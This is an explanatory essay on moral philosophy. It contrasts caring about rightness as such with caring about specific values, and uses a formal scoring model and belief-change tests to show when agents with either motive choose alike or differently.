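# Why agents that care about rightness as such and agents that care about specific values act alike, and when their choices differ

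## Caring about rightness as such and caring about specific values

De dicto moral motivation is a desire to do what is right as such, whatever that turns out to be. De re moral motivation is a desire, for their own sake, for particular things that are in fact right or that make acts right, such as a friend's welfare or honesty. Either motive can lead someone to sit with a sick friend. A person with the de dicto motive goes because going is right, while a person with the de re motive goes because the friend is lonely and would be glad of company. The friend's loneliness is a right-making feature, meaning that it makes the visit right.

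Philosophers had long used the two Latin terms in logic and the study of language. Their use for moral motives comes mostly from Michael Smith's book *The Moral Problem* (1994), which uses them in an argument about how moral judgements move people to act. Most later writing on the two motives responds to or defends that argument.

### Two readings of one sentence

The sentence "she wants to do what is right" is ambiguous in logical scope, because "right" may or may not be part of the content of her want. *Smith on Moral Fetishism* (Lillehammer 1997) explains this with W. V. Quine's example of someone who wants a sloop, a kind of sailing boat. On the de dicto reading, he wants to have a sloop, and any sloop would do. On the de re reading, he wants a particular sloop, perhaps one he saw in the harbour. He arguably needs the concept of a sloop to have the de dicto want, but he could want the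 boat in the harbour without knowing what kind of boat it is. The de re reading also requires that the boat exist, while the de dicto reading could be true even if nobody had ever built a sloop.

Moral desires work the same way. Carbonell (2013), in *De Dicto Desires and Morality as Fetish*, borrows a sentence from the philosopher James Dreier: "Kalista desires to do what is right." On the de re reading, Kalista has many separate desires, one for each thing that is in fact right. On the de dicto reading, she has a single standing desire to do whatever is right. She could have that single desire with no idea what is right, or with a badly wrong idea of it. Carbonell notes that if Kalista thought it right to beat up homeless people, she would want to do that.

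Smith writes sometimes of a desire to do what is right and sometimes of a desire to do what one believes is right, and Lillehammer distinguishes the two. On a de re reading, Kalista has the first desire only if something she wants really is right. She has the second if she believes that something she wants is right, even if she is mistaken. Someone who changes her basic values can want what she believes is right both before and after the change, but at most one of the two sets of values can give her a desire for what is in fact right. Smith's example concerns such a person, who counts as good throughout. Lillehammer therefore concludes that when Smith credits good people with de re desires, he must mean desires to do what they believe is right.

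Lillehammer gives the de dicto desire a conditional form, in which Kalista wants it to be the case that if an act is right, she performs it. This desire covers every right act, so together with the belief that keeping a certain promise is right, it gives her a desire to keep that promise. The conditional form is needed because if she merely wanted there to be some right act that she performs, one good deed would satisfy her, and nothing in that desire would make her change course each time her view of what is right changed.

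In the table below, R(a) means "act a is right" and D(a) means "she does a". The brackets after B contain what she believes, and those after W contain what she wants.

| Reading | Form | In words |
|---|---|---|
| De re, what is right | ∃a (R(a) ∧ W[D(a)]) | Some act is right, and she wants to do it |
| De re, what she believes is right | ∃a (B[R(a)] ∧ W[D(a)]) | She believes some act right, and she wants to do it |
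| De dicto, weak | W[∃a (R(a) ∧ D(a))] | She wants this: some act is right and she does it |
| De dicto, as the argument needs it | W[∀a (R(a) → D(a))] | She wants this: if an act is right, she does it |

A desire's scope alone does not make it a moral motive, though. Howard (2021), in *Moral Fetishism and a Third Desire for What's Right*, recalls Immanuel Kant's shopkeeper, who treats his customers honestly because a reputation for honesty is good for trade. Honest treatment is right and the shopkeeper wants to give it, so he satisfies the de re reading, but he cares only about his profits. The definition of de re moral motivation therefore also requires that the person hold the desire for its own sake.

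### Smith's argument and the voter

Smith was arguing against externalism, the view that a moral judgement moves a person to act only with the help of a separate desire. He defended internalism, which holds that a moral judgement motivates by itself, at least in rational people. In his version, someone who judges an act right either has some motive to do it or is practically irrational. Bosco (2025), in *Is De Dicto motivation manifestly a no-go?*, lists weakness of will, apathy and despair among the conditions that can break the link between judgement and motive, and adds that other motives may still outweigh the moral one. The two camps disagree about the amoralist, whom the philosopher David Brink brought into the debate. An amoralist sincerely judges an act right but, without being irrational, has no motive to do it. Internalists say that no such person is possible, while externalists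 say that the amoralist may be immoral but need not be irrational.

Smith starts from a claim he expects both camps to accept, which is that when good and strong-willed people change their minds about what is right, their motives reliably change too. His example is a voter who thinks it right to vote for the libertarians and means to do so. If a friend persuades him that he should vote for the social democrats instead, and he is good and strong-willed, he will now want to vote for them.

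Smith's argument has force when the friend talks the voter out of his fundamental political values, so that the features he now thinks make a vote right are not the ones he cared about before. In Zhang's (2021) retelling, in *Why de dicto desires are fetishistic*, the friend might instead show that the social democrats would better promote the values for which the voter had backed the libertarians. An externalist can easily explain such a case. Strandberg (2007), in *Externalism and the Content of Moral Motivation*, shows this with a person who refuses to give money to beggars because she expects them to spend it on drugs. When she learns that they will not, she judges that she ought to give and wants to give. She wanted to help people in need all along, and only her beliefs about the facts have changed.

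An internalist can say that the judgement itself produces the new motive. On this view, a rational person who comes to think it right to vote for the social democrats thereby comes to want to do so, and no further desire is needed to link the judgement to the motive. The new desire is a de re desire to cast that vote.

An externalist has to explain the voter's new motivation by a desire he already had, and Smith considers two candidates. The first is the voter's old de re desire to vote for the libertarians. But if judgements do not motivate by themselves, a change of judgement gives him no reason to lose that desire, and he might go on wanting to vote libertarian while thinking it wrong. The second is a standing de dicto desire to do what is right. This explains the change well. The voter wanted to do the right thing both before and after the argument, so when his belief about which vote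 is right changes, the vote he wants to cast changes with it.

Smith grants that this second explanation works but objects to the kind of person it describes. On this account, the voter's desire to vote for the social democrats now derives from his desire to do what is right, and so do all his other moral desires. Such a person can be called a "de dicto agent". *How Moral Knowledge Motivates* (Proctor 2010) quotes Dreier's comparison with someone who wants to eat whatever is on a certain list. If the keeper of the list writes down "avocado", this person wants avocados, even though at the moment they cannot stand them. Smith says that good people care directly about things like honesty and their children, and that caring only about doing what one believes right is "a fetish or moral vice, not the one and only moral virtue". He compares it with Bernard Williams's case of a man who can save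 either his wife or a stranger from drowning, and who saves his wife after reflecting that morality permits it. Williams says the man has "one thought too many". Smith concludes that if externalists can explain the voter only by turning good people into fetishists, externalism is false.

Internalists and externalists both expect the voter to vote for the social democrats, but they disagree about why. Smith settles the dispute by appealing to a moral intuition about what good people are like, not to a further observation of conduct. Zhang reports that Smith later explained that by good and strong-willed people he meant those who reliably bring their motives into line with their moral judgements and do not suffer from weakness of will. That makes the starting observation nearly true by definition. Lillehammer thinks an externalist could simply say that we call people good and strong-willed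 only if their motives follow their judgements, and that psychological make-up explains why some people are like that.

Externalists also have more options than these two candidates. Strandberg describes a person who changes their view of what makes acts right, and who already had some desire to perform acts with the newly important features. Someone who abandons egoism for a more altruistic view, for example, has probably cared about other people's needs before. That old de re desire can then explain the new conduct. Strandberg admits that such a desire will not exist in every case, but the explanation fails only where it is missing. Lillehammer adds that an externalist can accept that a moral belief directly causes a new underived desire, as long as failing to form that desire need not be irrational.

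### The dispute over the fetishism charge

Most of the replies attack the charge of fetishism itself. Lillehammer observes that Williams's husband never changes his mind, so the case doesn't show what moves a good person who does. He imagines instead a man who has always thought morality undemanding and comes to believe that it requires him to give up everything he has, perhaps even his life. If at first only a desire to do what is right moves this man to make the sacrifice, he is not obviously a fetishist. David Copp, Sigrún Svavarsdóttir and other externalists argue that a good person can have both motives. Copp imagines Dena, who cares about the well-being of her family and friends and then also acquires a desire to do whatever is right. She cares about them as much as before, so there seems to be no reason to think less of her. Carbonell likewise treats the two motives as complementary,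 with the de dicto desire regulating what a person does out of direct concern.

Zhang defends the charge of fetishism even against Dena, using R. Jay Wallace's definition of a fetish as an investment of interest and attention in something that does not merit it. A man with an erotic attachment to his shoes is a shoe fetishist however many other things he loves. Likewise, a de dicto desire would be a fetish in Dena too if rightness is not worth caring about in itself. Howard sets out one argument that it is not, on which rightness only measures how strongly moral reasons support an act, much as tallness measures height but does not itself have a height. Someone who desires rightness as such would then desire the measure and not what it measures. Svavarsdóttir thinks there is nothing odd in caring whether one acts rightly or wrongly, and a reader who agrees is unlikely to find the comparison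 decisive.

One of two objections Bosco has recently added concerns Haley, who wants to eat whatever is healthy and relies on doctors and dietitians to tell her what that is. Few people would call her vicious. To be moved directly by what makes food healthy, she would need very specific desires. The vitamin K in leafy vegetables is good for most people but bad for someone who takes the blood thinner warfarin, so she would have to want something like "high in vitamin K, when not on warfarin". That seems a lot to ask of a health-conscious eater. The objection works by analogy, and a defender of Smith can answer that we owe our friends a direct concern that we do not owe to food. Still, it challenges Smith's claim that common sense condemns de dicto motivation, since common sense does not condemn it in every case.

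Bosco's other objection uses the voter example again. Sean comes to believe that voting for the social democrats is right, but the libertarians would serve his financial interests better. He decides that doing what is right matters more and votes for the social democrats for that reason. Bosco finds Sean's motive commendable and sees no weakness of will in him. The example shows at most that a de dicto motive can be a decent one to act on when it conflicts with self-interest. Smith objected to the idea of a person whose moral desires all come from this motive, and the example does not show that such a person would be good.

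Howard questions the shared assumption that "a desire to do what's right" has only two readings. Linguists recognise a third. Jules tries a Big Kahuna burger, which for this example is any burger with a pineapple slice and yellow hibiscus sauce, and comes to crave burgers with that combination. He has no particular burger in mind, so the usual de re reading is false of him. He has never heard the name, so the de dicto reading is false too. But it is still true that he wants a Big Kahuna burger, because he wants a kind of burger for the features that define that kind. In the same way, someone may want to perform acts of the right kind because of the features that make them right, without thinking of them as right. Howard argues that this third desire has the main strength of each familiar reading. It is a desire for what is in fact right, which a de dicto desire need not be, and Kant's shopkeeper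 lacks it, because he has no interest in the right kind of act as such. The proposal depends on contested claims about how reports of desire work, and Howard does not fully endorse it. But it fits much of what philosophers have meant by de re moral motivation, since a person who cares about relieving suffering wants acts of a kind, not only the one act in front of her.

The dispute remains open. Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, revises much of the 1994 book but keeps the claim that moral judgement and motivation are in some way necessarily connected. Philosophers now also use the fetishism charge in the debate over moral worth, which is about when a right act earns its agent praise. On the Kantian account, agents earn praise only if they act because the act is right. Lerm (2024), in *What is moral fetishism?*, reports that accounts requiring agents to act from the features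 that make the act right have displaced the Kantian one in recent years, and that the fetishism charge is one popular argument for the change.

Praise and blame aside, Sean's vote reveals little about his motive. Bosco can stipulate that Sean acted from a desire to do what is right, but someone who met him at the polling station could not know this. Sean would have cast the same vote if the argument with his friend had made him care directly about the people whom social democratic policies help, and care enough to bear the cost. What choices would reveal which motive an agent has?

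## Why the two agents choose alike while their moral beliefs stay fixed

Arpaly's *Moral Worth* describes two people, Diana and Deirdre, who both consistently act well. Diana cares about morality de dicto, or rightness as such, while Deirdre cares about it de re, through specific values. Arpaly admits that the contrast is schematic, since the good people we know have some of each motive and many others. Simplifying the motives makes it easier to find choices that would reveal them. Here Diana is a de dicto agent and Deirdre is a "fixed de re agent", whose specific values would stay the same even if her moral beliefs changed. Both also want ordinary things such as money and a pleasant evening.

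### Scoring options by their features

A prediction needs a rule that picks out the option each woman would choose from a given set. Dietrich and List (2017) provide most of what is needed in *What Matters and How it Matters*. They represent a moral theory by specifying which properties of the options matter in a given situation and how those properties weigh against each other. An available option is right if its relevant properties weigh at least as much as those of each alternative. In the simplest case, each property's weight is a positive or negative number, and one sums these weights for each option.

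Their subject is moral theories, not people's motives. The model below applies their additive case to Diana and Deirdre. The model, its numbers and the proof that follows are illustrations.

Let xᵢ(a) be the amount of feature i that option a has, and let wᵢ be the weight of that feature in the theory Diana accepts. The choiceworthiness of an option is how good a choice it is according to the theory:

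C(a) = w₁x₁(a) + w₂x₂(a) + … + wₙxₙ(a)

Diana has no separate desire for any of these features. She wants to do what is right, with some strength k greater than zero, and her non-moral desires add a further amount N(a), which may be negative:

Diana's score for a = k × C(a) + N(a)

Deirdre cares about the features themselves, with weights v₁ to vₙ of her own. She may accept the same theory as Diana or have no theory at all, because her moral beliefs play no part in her score:

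Deirdre's score for a = v₁x₁(a) + v₂x₂(a) + … + vₙxₙ(a) + N(a)

The two agents have the same non-moral desires and the same beliefs about the facts. Each chooses the option with the highest score, and may take either if two options tie for the top.

The strength k describes Diana rather than her theory. In *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, Makins (2025) distinguishes how much value a theory assigns to an option from how much a person would want that option, supposing the theory were true. People differ in how far they will give up their own interests for morality, so Makins treats moral conscientiousness as a matter of degree. Someone with a low k may deserve moral criticism, but in his view she is not irrational in the sense of failing to pursue her own ends.

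### A painful truth

In one of Makins's examples, a person wonders whether to tell a friend the truth about the friend's terrible singing voice. Suppose telling the truth has one unit of honesty and lowers the friend's welfare by one unit, while saying nothing scores zero on both. Diana is certain of a theory on which honesty has weight 3 and a friend's welfare has weight 2, and her k is 1. Deirdre cares about honesty with strength 3 and about her friend's welfare with strength 2.

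Both agents give telling the truth a score of 3 × 1 + 2 × (−1) = 1 and saying nothing a score of 0, so both tell the truth if neither has anything else at stake. They would also agree about other truths, telling those that lower the friend's welfare by less than 1.5 units and withholding those that lower it by more.

If the conversation would be awkward for the speaker, the score for telling the truth drops by 1.5 to −0.5, and both say nothing. If Diana cared twice as much about doing what is right, her k would be 2 and her score 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, so she would speak. Deirdre would also speak if she cared twice as much about honesty and about her friend, with weights of 6 and 4. Doubling k can change the choice when self-interest conflicts with the moral features, but not when only moral features are in play, because then it doubles every score.

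### The proof

Suppose that Diana is certain of one theory and that each of Deirdre's weights equals the theory's weight multiplied by k, so that vᵢ = k × wᵢ for every feature. Substituting this into Deirdre's score gives

k × w₁x₁(a) + … + k × wₙxₙ(a) + N(a) = k × C(a) + N(a)

which is Diana's score. The two women therefore give every option the same score, whichever option it is. On any menu the option that comes top for one comes top for the other, so they choose alike from every menu. This holds for any number of options and features, and for non-moral desires of any size.

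If Deirdre's weights were 3 and 1 instead of 3 and 2, she would still tell the truth about the singing, but she would also tell a truth that harmed her friend by two units, and Diana would not. This difference would come from their weights rather than their motives, since someone with either motive could have either set of weights. If Diana were instead certain of a theory with weights 3 and 1, she would act just as this Deirdre does.

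The two agents can choose alike even if their scores differ, because multiplying all of someone's scores by a positive number, or adding the same amount to each, does not change their order. Deirdre could feel everything twice as strongly as Diana, including her wish for a pleasant evening, and still make the same choices.

The proof also does not depend on adding up weights. Jonathan Dancy, whom Dietrich and List quote, thinks that the same feature can count for an act in one case and against it in another. An act's illegality is usually a reason not to do it, but it can be a reason to do it as a protest against a bad law. Dietrich and List call such theories holistic. Because these theories cannot give illegality a fixed weight, the choiceworthiness C(a) would be a more complicated function of the features than a weighted sum. As long as Deirdre's concern for those features follows the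 same function, multiplied by k, her scores still equal Diana's.

The list of features must include everything that either woman cares about. Schwarz, discussing Dietrich and List's approach, points out that real people care whether taking the biscuit would be polite, and politeness is not a property of the biscuit. Dietrich and List use a similar example from Amartya Sen. At a dinner party, it is greedy to take the biggest piece of cake. A polite guest may take the medium piece when a big one is on the plate, but not when the only other piece is small. Fixed scores for the pieces can't fit both verdicts, because the medium piece would have to be both as good as the small one and worse. Adding the feature "biggest on offer" solves the problem, but an observer who left it out might mistake good manners for inconsistency. The proof allows such features because it compares the two women's scores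 within one menu at a time.

Agents with both motives can also choose the same way. Suppose someone has a desire for rightness of strength d and also cares directly about honesty and her friends, with weights r times those of her theory. If the two motives simply add up, her score is (d + r) × C(a) + N(a). Only the sum of d and r then affects what she does, so her choices can reveal that sum but not d or r separately. Lenman (2003), in *Non-Cognitivism and the Dimensions of Evaluative Judgement*, describes a person who desires to do a certain thing and also desires to act as a better-informed and cleverer version of herself would want. Lenman suggests that the two desires together measure how much she cares about acting on her judgements, the first de re and the second de dicto. He doesn't say that they add up in this simple way.

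### Why a thousand more choices do not help

It is tempting to think that anyone who watched these women for long enough would see a difference. Bayes' rule, which states how evidence should change the odds between two hypotheses, shows why this is wrong:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the choice if she is Diana ÷ probability of the choice if she is Deirdre)

Suppose a stranger watches a woman who is either Diana or the matching Deirdre, and starts with even odds on which she is. The woman tells a friend a painful truth even though this lowers welfare by one unit. Either woman would do this, so the ratio of the two probabilities is 1 and the odds stay even, as they would after a thousand such choices. Allowing for lapses does not change this. If each woman tells the truth only 95% of the time, the chance of a thousand honest answers in a row is about 5 in 10²³ for both, so the ratio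 is still 1.

The stranger soon learns from the thousand choices that she is honest, but not why she is honest. The choices are good evidence against a third hypothesis, that she is a flatterer who tells painful truths only half the time. Each honest answer multiplies the odds against the flatterer by 0.95 ÷ 0.5, or 1.9, so ten of them multiply the odds by more than 600.

However, a real observer does not know that the weights match. Suppose the stranger starts with even odds on the two motives, and thinks that 80% of people with Diana's motive accept a theory that favours speaking up in such cases, while only 60% of people with Deirdre's motive care enough about honesty to do so. Leaving lapses aside, the first honest answer shifts the odds to 4 to 3 in favour of Diana's motive. The next 999 answers do not change the odds, because everyone who speaks up once in this model speaks up every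 time. The shift depends entirely on the stranger's guess about which values go with which motive, and the opposite guess would have shifted the odds towards Deirdre's motive. More varied choices would narrow down the weights, but an agent with either motive could have whatever weights emerged.

Dietrich and List describe a similar problem for moral theories. Two theories can agree about which acts are right in every situation and still disagree about what makes them right. Derek Parfit argued that the best versions of three rival moral theories come close to this. Dietrich and List compare such theories with the scientific theories W. V. Quine discussed, which explain the same observations in different ways. Two hypotheses are observationally equivalent if they predict the same behaviour across a given set of situations. Diana and Deirdre are closer to each other than Parfit's theories are,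 since both respond to the same features in the same proportions. But their agreement is less secure. It lasts only while certain conditions hold, so evidence could still tell them apart.

When two agents choose alike, their feelings probably will not show which motive each one has. Arpaly thinks people often mistakenly picture de re motivation as warm and emotional and de dicto motivation as cold resolve. Someone can care intensely about doing the right thing, and a tired or depressed person can act for a friend's sake while feeling very little. *Moral Uncertainty and Fetishistic Motivation* also says that the two motives are hard to tell apart by how they feel, even in people who have no moral doubts. It adds that Smith never argued against the de dicto motive by claiming that good people do not feel it.

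### What the proof assumes

The proof needs five conditions that real life may not supply:

- Diana's moral beliefs do not change. If she came to accept a theory with different weights, her scores would change and Deirdre's would not, which is why Arpaly calls a change of belief the "litmus test".
- She has no moral uncertainty. If she divided her credence, or degree of belief, among several theories, she would need a way to combine them, such as averaging their choiceworthiness scores in proportion to her credence in each.
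- Diana's theory and Deirdre's values both give a weight to every feature that comes up. A new kind of situation may contain a feature to which only one of them gives a weight.
- Deirdre's attachments are stable. Lillehammer describes a woman who has grown tired of her husband and for a while does not care about his feelings. For that time the weight she gives them is zero, whatever her moral judgement.
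- Diana's desire for rightness comes in degrees. She wants one act more than another in proportion to how much more choiceworthy it is.

Without degrees, Diana and Deirdre can choose differently even though neither has changed her mind about anything.

### Wanting the right act, or wanting to act as rightly as possible

Taken literally, Lillehammer's conditional desire to perform an act if it is right has no degrees. If telling the truth is right, Diana frustrates the desire as much by saying nothing as by telling a cruel lie. An agent with this desire gives the right act a fixed bonus and every other act none, and the rest of each act's value to her comes from her non-moral desires. We can call her "all-or-nothing Diana" to distinguish her from the graded Diana of the proof. For both, the right act is the one with the highest choiceworthiness on the menu.

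When only morality is at stake, all-or-nothing Diana chooses the right act, as Deirdre does. Their choices can differ when the right act is unpleasant. Suppose the friend with the terrible voice asks what people think of it. The agent can tell the truth, say nothing, or praise the singing so warmly that the friend enters a talent show and gets jeered off the stage. The weights are 3 and 2 as before, graded Diana's k is 1, and the bonus for the right act is also 1.

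| Option | Honesty | Friend's welfare | Choiceworthiness | Non-moral appeal | Total for Deirdre and graded Diana | Total for all-or-nothing Diana |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the truth | 1 | −1 | 1 | −2 | −1 | −1 |
| Say nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** | 0 |
| Praise the singing | −1 | −2 | −7 | 1 | −6 | **1** |

Deirdre finds the truth too awkward and stays silent. All-or-nothing Diana also finds it too awkward, but she lies and praises the singing, because silence and lying are both wrong and praise makes for a nicer evening. Changing the size of her bonus would never make her stay silent, because lying always beats silence by one point. She would tell the truth if the bonus were above 3 and lie if it were below 3.

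All-or-nothing Diana also ignores how much is at stake. Suppose the brakes on the friend's car are failing, and the friend hates being lectured about the car. Telling the truth about the brakes has one unit of honesty and gains the friend 20 units of welfare, so its choiceworthiness is 43. Telling the truth about the singing still has a choiceworthiness of 1. If either conversation would give the speaker 5 points of unpleasantness, Deirdre and graded Diana speak up about the brakes and keep quiet about the singing. All-or-nothing Diana gets the same bonus for either conversation, so she raises both subjects if the bonus is above 5 and neither if it is below 5.

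Smith's later paper *Evaluation, Uncertainty, and Motivation* (2004, first published in 2002) says that someone who judges an act desirable conveys how important she thinks it is to act that way, and that she may hold this view with more or less confidence. Lenman, reviewing the paper, lists three ways in which such judgements vary. Certitude is how confident the person is, robustness is how well that confidence survives new information, and importance is how much she thinks the thing matters. Certitude and robustness are easy to confuse with importance. In an example from Ridge, someone may be more certain that pain is bad than that white lies are permissible, but her confidence is separate from how valuable or bad she judges a thing to be.

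Smith holds that the strength of a rational person's motivation depends separately on certitude and importance. Great confidence about a minor matter can outweigh a faint suspicion about a grave one, or the reverse. He used this against noncognitivists, who think that moral judgements are more like desires than beliefs. As *Attitudinal Ambivalence* summarises the argument, desire-like attitudes vary only in strength and in stability over time, whereas moral judgements vary in certitude, importance and stability. Lenman thinks noncognitivists can answer this argument, but he accepts Smith's observation about motivation, so that observation does not depend on which of them is right about moral judgement.

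In the proof, Diana is fully certain of her theory and never meets information that shakes it, so importance is the only one of the three that varies from case to case. Graded Diana responds to importance, because her score for the brakes is 43 times her score for the singing before the awkwardness is subtracted. All-or-nothing Diana ignores it. Smith, an internalist, holds that this sensitivity needs no further desire. Externalists who explain the same conduct by a de dicto desire have to build importance into that desire. They can say that Diana wants to act as rightly as possible, not only to perform the right act. The desire would still be de dicto, so this natural amendment changes the externalist's view little.

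Philosophers who write about moral uncertainty have their own reasons to prefer degrees of rightness. *Moral Uncertainty and Fetishistic Motivation* argues that a person who thinks eating meat might be wrong also needs to know how wrong it might be, and how strong the opposing reasons are, before she can decide what to do. In a passage Makins quotes, William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord define morally conscientious people as those who "prefer doing right to doing wrong and are indifferent between different right-doings". The definition leaves open whether such people prefer a small wrong to a large one. But the decision method the three defend uses choiceworthiness scores and assumes that a conscientious person's preferences follow them, so their agent is closer to graded Diana.

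Some moral theories don't include degrees of rightness or wrongness that Diana's desire could follow. Makins gives the example of the Ten Commandments, which forbid certain acts without ranking them or specifying how bad each one is. Dietrich and List contrast two theories about rights. Under the first, which Robert Nozick called a "utilitarianism of rights", people should violate as few rights as possible. Under the stricter one, only acts that violate no rights are permissible, so if every available act violates some right, none is permissible and none ranks above another. Diana would then get no guidance from the stricter theory, even if she were certain of it and her desire could vary finely, whereas a Deirdre who hated each violation of someone's rights would still choose the act with the fewest. Makins suggests that people in this position can suppose the rule is true and ask themselves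 how much they would want each option. People may well do this, but it is hard to see where Diana would get those preferences if all her moral desires come from wanting to do what is right according to her theory.

A response that stays the same whatever the stakes would not prove that someone's motive was de dicto, because Deirdre could respond that way too. Some people would keep any promise with the same determination, whether it concerned a library book or a life, and they may care about promises for their own sake. One could even make Deirdre match all-or-nothing Diana exactly, by giving her a desire for options with the feature "has the highest total of three times honesty plus twice the friend's welfare among those on offer". Dietrich and List face a similar difficulty, since a theory that may appeal to any property can reproduce any set of verdicts. They suggest leaving out properties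 too far-fetched to matter morally. The same restriction seems fair for desires, as hardly anyone who cares about a friend wants options with that feature. A response that varies with the stakes counts against all-or-nothing Diana, but we would expect it from both graded Diana and Deirdre.

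## Changing a moral belief to see whether conduct follows

Diana, who cares about rightness as such, and Deirdre, who cares about specific values, choose alike only while Diana's moral theory and Deirdre's values give the same weights to the same features. To separate them, Arpaly imagines that a clever teacher, a book or a wicked neuroscientist convinces both women that morality requires an act they have so far rightly refused to do. Diana starts doing it, but Deirdre still refuses and might answer "if this is wrong, I don't want to be right" if someone asks her about it.

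Deirdre now believes, as firmly as Diana does, that morality requires the act, but she still won't do it. If the teacher's argument had failed to convince her, we could infer nothing about her motive from her refusal, since an unconvinced Diana would refuse too.

In Arpaly's version, the new belief is false. If the teacher had been right, Deirdre would have cared about the wrong things, or about the right things in the wrong proportions. The test would still show that her conduct did not follow her moral beliefs, but her values would not count as de re moral motivation, which requires caring about what is in fact right.

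### The singing example with a new belief

We can reuse the example of the friend with the terrible singing voice, except that the friend now sings only at home, so praise will not lead to a talent show. A compliment would add one unit of welfare by pleasing the friend and subtract one unit of honesty. Honesty still has a weight of 3 and welfare a weight of 2. We assume that these weights are correct and that only morality is at stake.

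Both women still score the truth at 1, silence at 0 and the compliment at −3 + 2 = −1, so both tell the truth. Then the teacher persuades them that a friend's welfare deserves a weight of 4. For Diana, the truth now scores 3 − 4 = −1 and the compliment −3 + 4 = 1, so she lies. Deirdre's own weights are still 3 and 2, so she tells the truth, but she thinks she is doing wrong.

A stranger who knew about the teacher could now use a single answer as evidence of whether the woman was Diana or Deirdre. Suppose that each woman picks her top-scoring option 95% of the time. Diana then lies 95% of the time and Deirdre at most 5%, so a single lie multiplies the odds in favour of Diana by at least 19. A thousand answers before the lesson would not have changed the odds. The calculation assumes that the woman must be either Diana or Deirdre, so it leaves out agents whose specific values change along with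 their moral beliefs.

The new belief also has to change which option ranks best. If the teacher had raised welfare's weight only to 2.5, telling the truth would still score highest for Diana, at 0.5, and both women would continue to do it. All three options tie at a weight of 3, and Diana lies only if the weight is higher than that.

If a person has both motives, the test shows which is stronger. The person described earlier has a desire for rightness of strength d and direct concerns with r times the original weights. Her earlier choices revealed only the sum d + r. Once she believes that welfare weighs 4, telling the truth scores r − d and giving the compliment scores d − r, so she lies if her desire for rightness is stronger and tells the truth if her direct concerns are.

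A series of lessons could measure the ratio of her direct concern to her desire for rightness, r ÷ d. If W is the weight that she now thinks welfare deserves, she lies once W − 3 is greater than r ÷ d. Someone whose direct concern was twice as strong as her desire for rightness would keep telling the truth until a teacher convinced her that welfare deserved a weight above 5. Nobody can adjust a real person's moral beliefs so finely, but the calculation shows why someone who keeps telling the truth after one lesson may still have a de dicto motive.

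### Why a new fact will not do

Suppose Diana and Deirdre are each about to give Sasha a pill they believe is a vitamin. They learn that it is poison, and both put it away. Each used to think she ought to give Sasha the pill and now thinks she ought not to, so in both cases conduct has followed a change in moral belief. But Deirdre puts the pill away because she cares about Sasha's health, as she did all along.

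Diana responds to the facts as readily as Deirdre does. Strandberg points out that someone with a de dicto desire to do what is right thinks an act right because of its other properties. If she learns that the act lacks those properties, she may stop thinking it right, in which case she loses her motive for doing it.

The test therefore needs a change in an underived moral belief. Aboodi (2013), in *Why Good People Reevaluate Underived Moral Beliefs?*, counts a belief as underived if the person does not think its justification depends entirely on other moral principles. For example, the belief that we ought to respect human rights is derived if someone holds it only because respect for human rights makes the world happier. It is underived if they regard it as fundamental or have never asked whether it rests on another principle. Smith's voter, whose friend talks him out of his fundamental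 values, changes an underived belief.

The classification describes how a particular person thinks, so a lesson that is a good test for one person can be useless for another. If someone supports human rights only for the sake of happiness, evidence that respecting them makes people less happy would weaken her support whichever of the two motives she has, so her response would not show which one it is.

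The singing example has two matched versions. In the first, the women learn that this friend takes both criticism and praise twice as much to heart as they had thought, so the truth lowers welfare by two units and the compliment raises it by two. In the second, the friend is as they thought, but the teacher persuades them that welfare matters twice as much as they had thought.

| What changes | Diana's scores for truth, silence and compliment | Deirdre's scores for truth, silence and compliment | What they do |
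|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1, 0, −1 | 1, 0, −1 | Both tell the truth |
| A fact: the effects on welfare double | −1, 0, 1 | −1, 0, 1 | Both lie |
| An underived belief: the weight of welfare doubles | −1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, −1 | Diana lies, Deirdre tells the truth |

Diana's scores are the same whether she has learned a fact or revised her ethics, so her conduct does not depend on which change occurred, but Deirdre's does. An observer who wants to tell the two women apart has to know which change it was.

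In a second version of Strandberg's example, the person who refuses to give money to beggars changes her view of what makes acts right, without learning anything new about drugs. She used to think it important to help people become able to look after themselves, and she did not believe a gift of money would do that. Now she thinks helping people in need is what matters. Only this version could show whether her conduct follows her moral beliefs as such.

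It is easy to pick an example that cannot separate the two motives because the agent's old values, combined with the new facts, already predict the new conduct. Bosco illustrates the link between judgement and motive with a volunteer collecting for a charity that protects bees. The person he approaches sees no reason to give until he explains the bee crisis and its effects on the environment, after which she thinks she should give and wants to. As Bosco notes, concern for the environment might explain this. Another of Bosco's examples, taken from Smith, does involve a change in an underived belief, as a strict utilitarian comes to think that utilitarianism is wrong.

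### Changing the belief without changing the desires

Changing an underived belief can still give a misleading result if the agent already has a desire that favours the new conduct, as in Strandberg's reply to Smith. In his second version, the new view may only prompt the person to notice that giving to beggars helps people in need, which she wanted to do all along. An agent with fixed de re desires would then look as if she were following her new belief. Arpaly's test is safer if the teacher recommends an act that nothing in Deirdre's values favours. The singing example is riskier because Deirdre does care about her friend's welfare, and a lesson about welfare might make her notice how much the truth would hurt.

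Arpaly mentions people who adopt a false moral view to justify selfish things they already want to do. She asks whether their ignorance excuses them, but such people would also make the test unreliable, because their desire produces their belief. Someone who dreads an awkward conversation, for example, may talk herself into thinking that kindness matters more than honesty. Her belief and her conduct then change together, though a desire to do what is right may play no part. This is less likely if she learns the belief from a teacher who has no stake in the conversation.

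A teacher who argues for animal welfare by showing slaughterhouse footage may change what Deirdre cares about as well as what she believes. An abstract argument is less likely to change both, though it may also be less likely to convince her.

Some philosophers would doubt that this test could be applied to a really good person. Arpaly expects neo-Aristotelians, who think virtue requires wisdom, to say that a fully virtuous person has no false moral beliefs and would stop being fully virtuous if a neurosurgeon gave her one. Arpaly replies that being clever is no more a part of being good than being strong or rich is. Strandberg also describes a type of good person who reliably recognises what makes acts right and so never changes her mind about it.

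Even if the test can't be applied to perfect people, it can be applied to everyone else. Aboodi thinks that good people can hold false moral beliefs, and that even those with true ones can meet misleading evidence against them, such as counter-arguments, unexpected implications, the contrary opinions of people they respect, and signs that the tradition they learned from is unreliable. Any of these could change someone's underived belief without changing her view of the act's effects.

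### Acting against a belief one already holds

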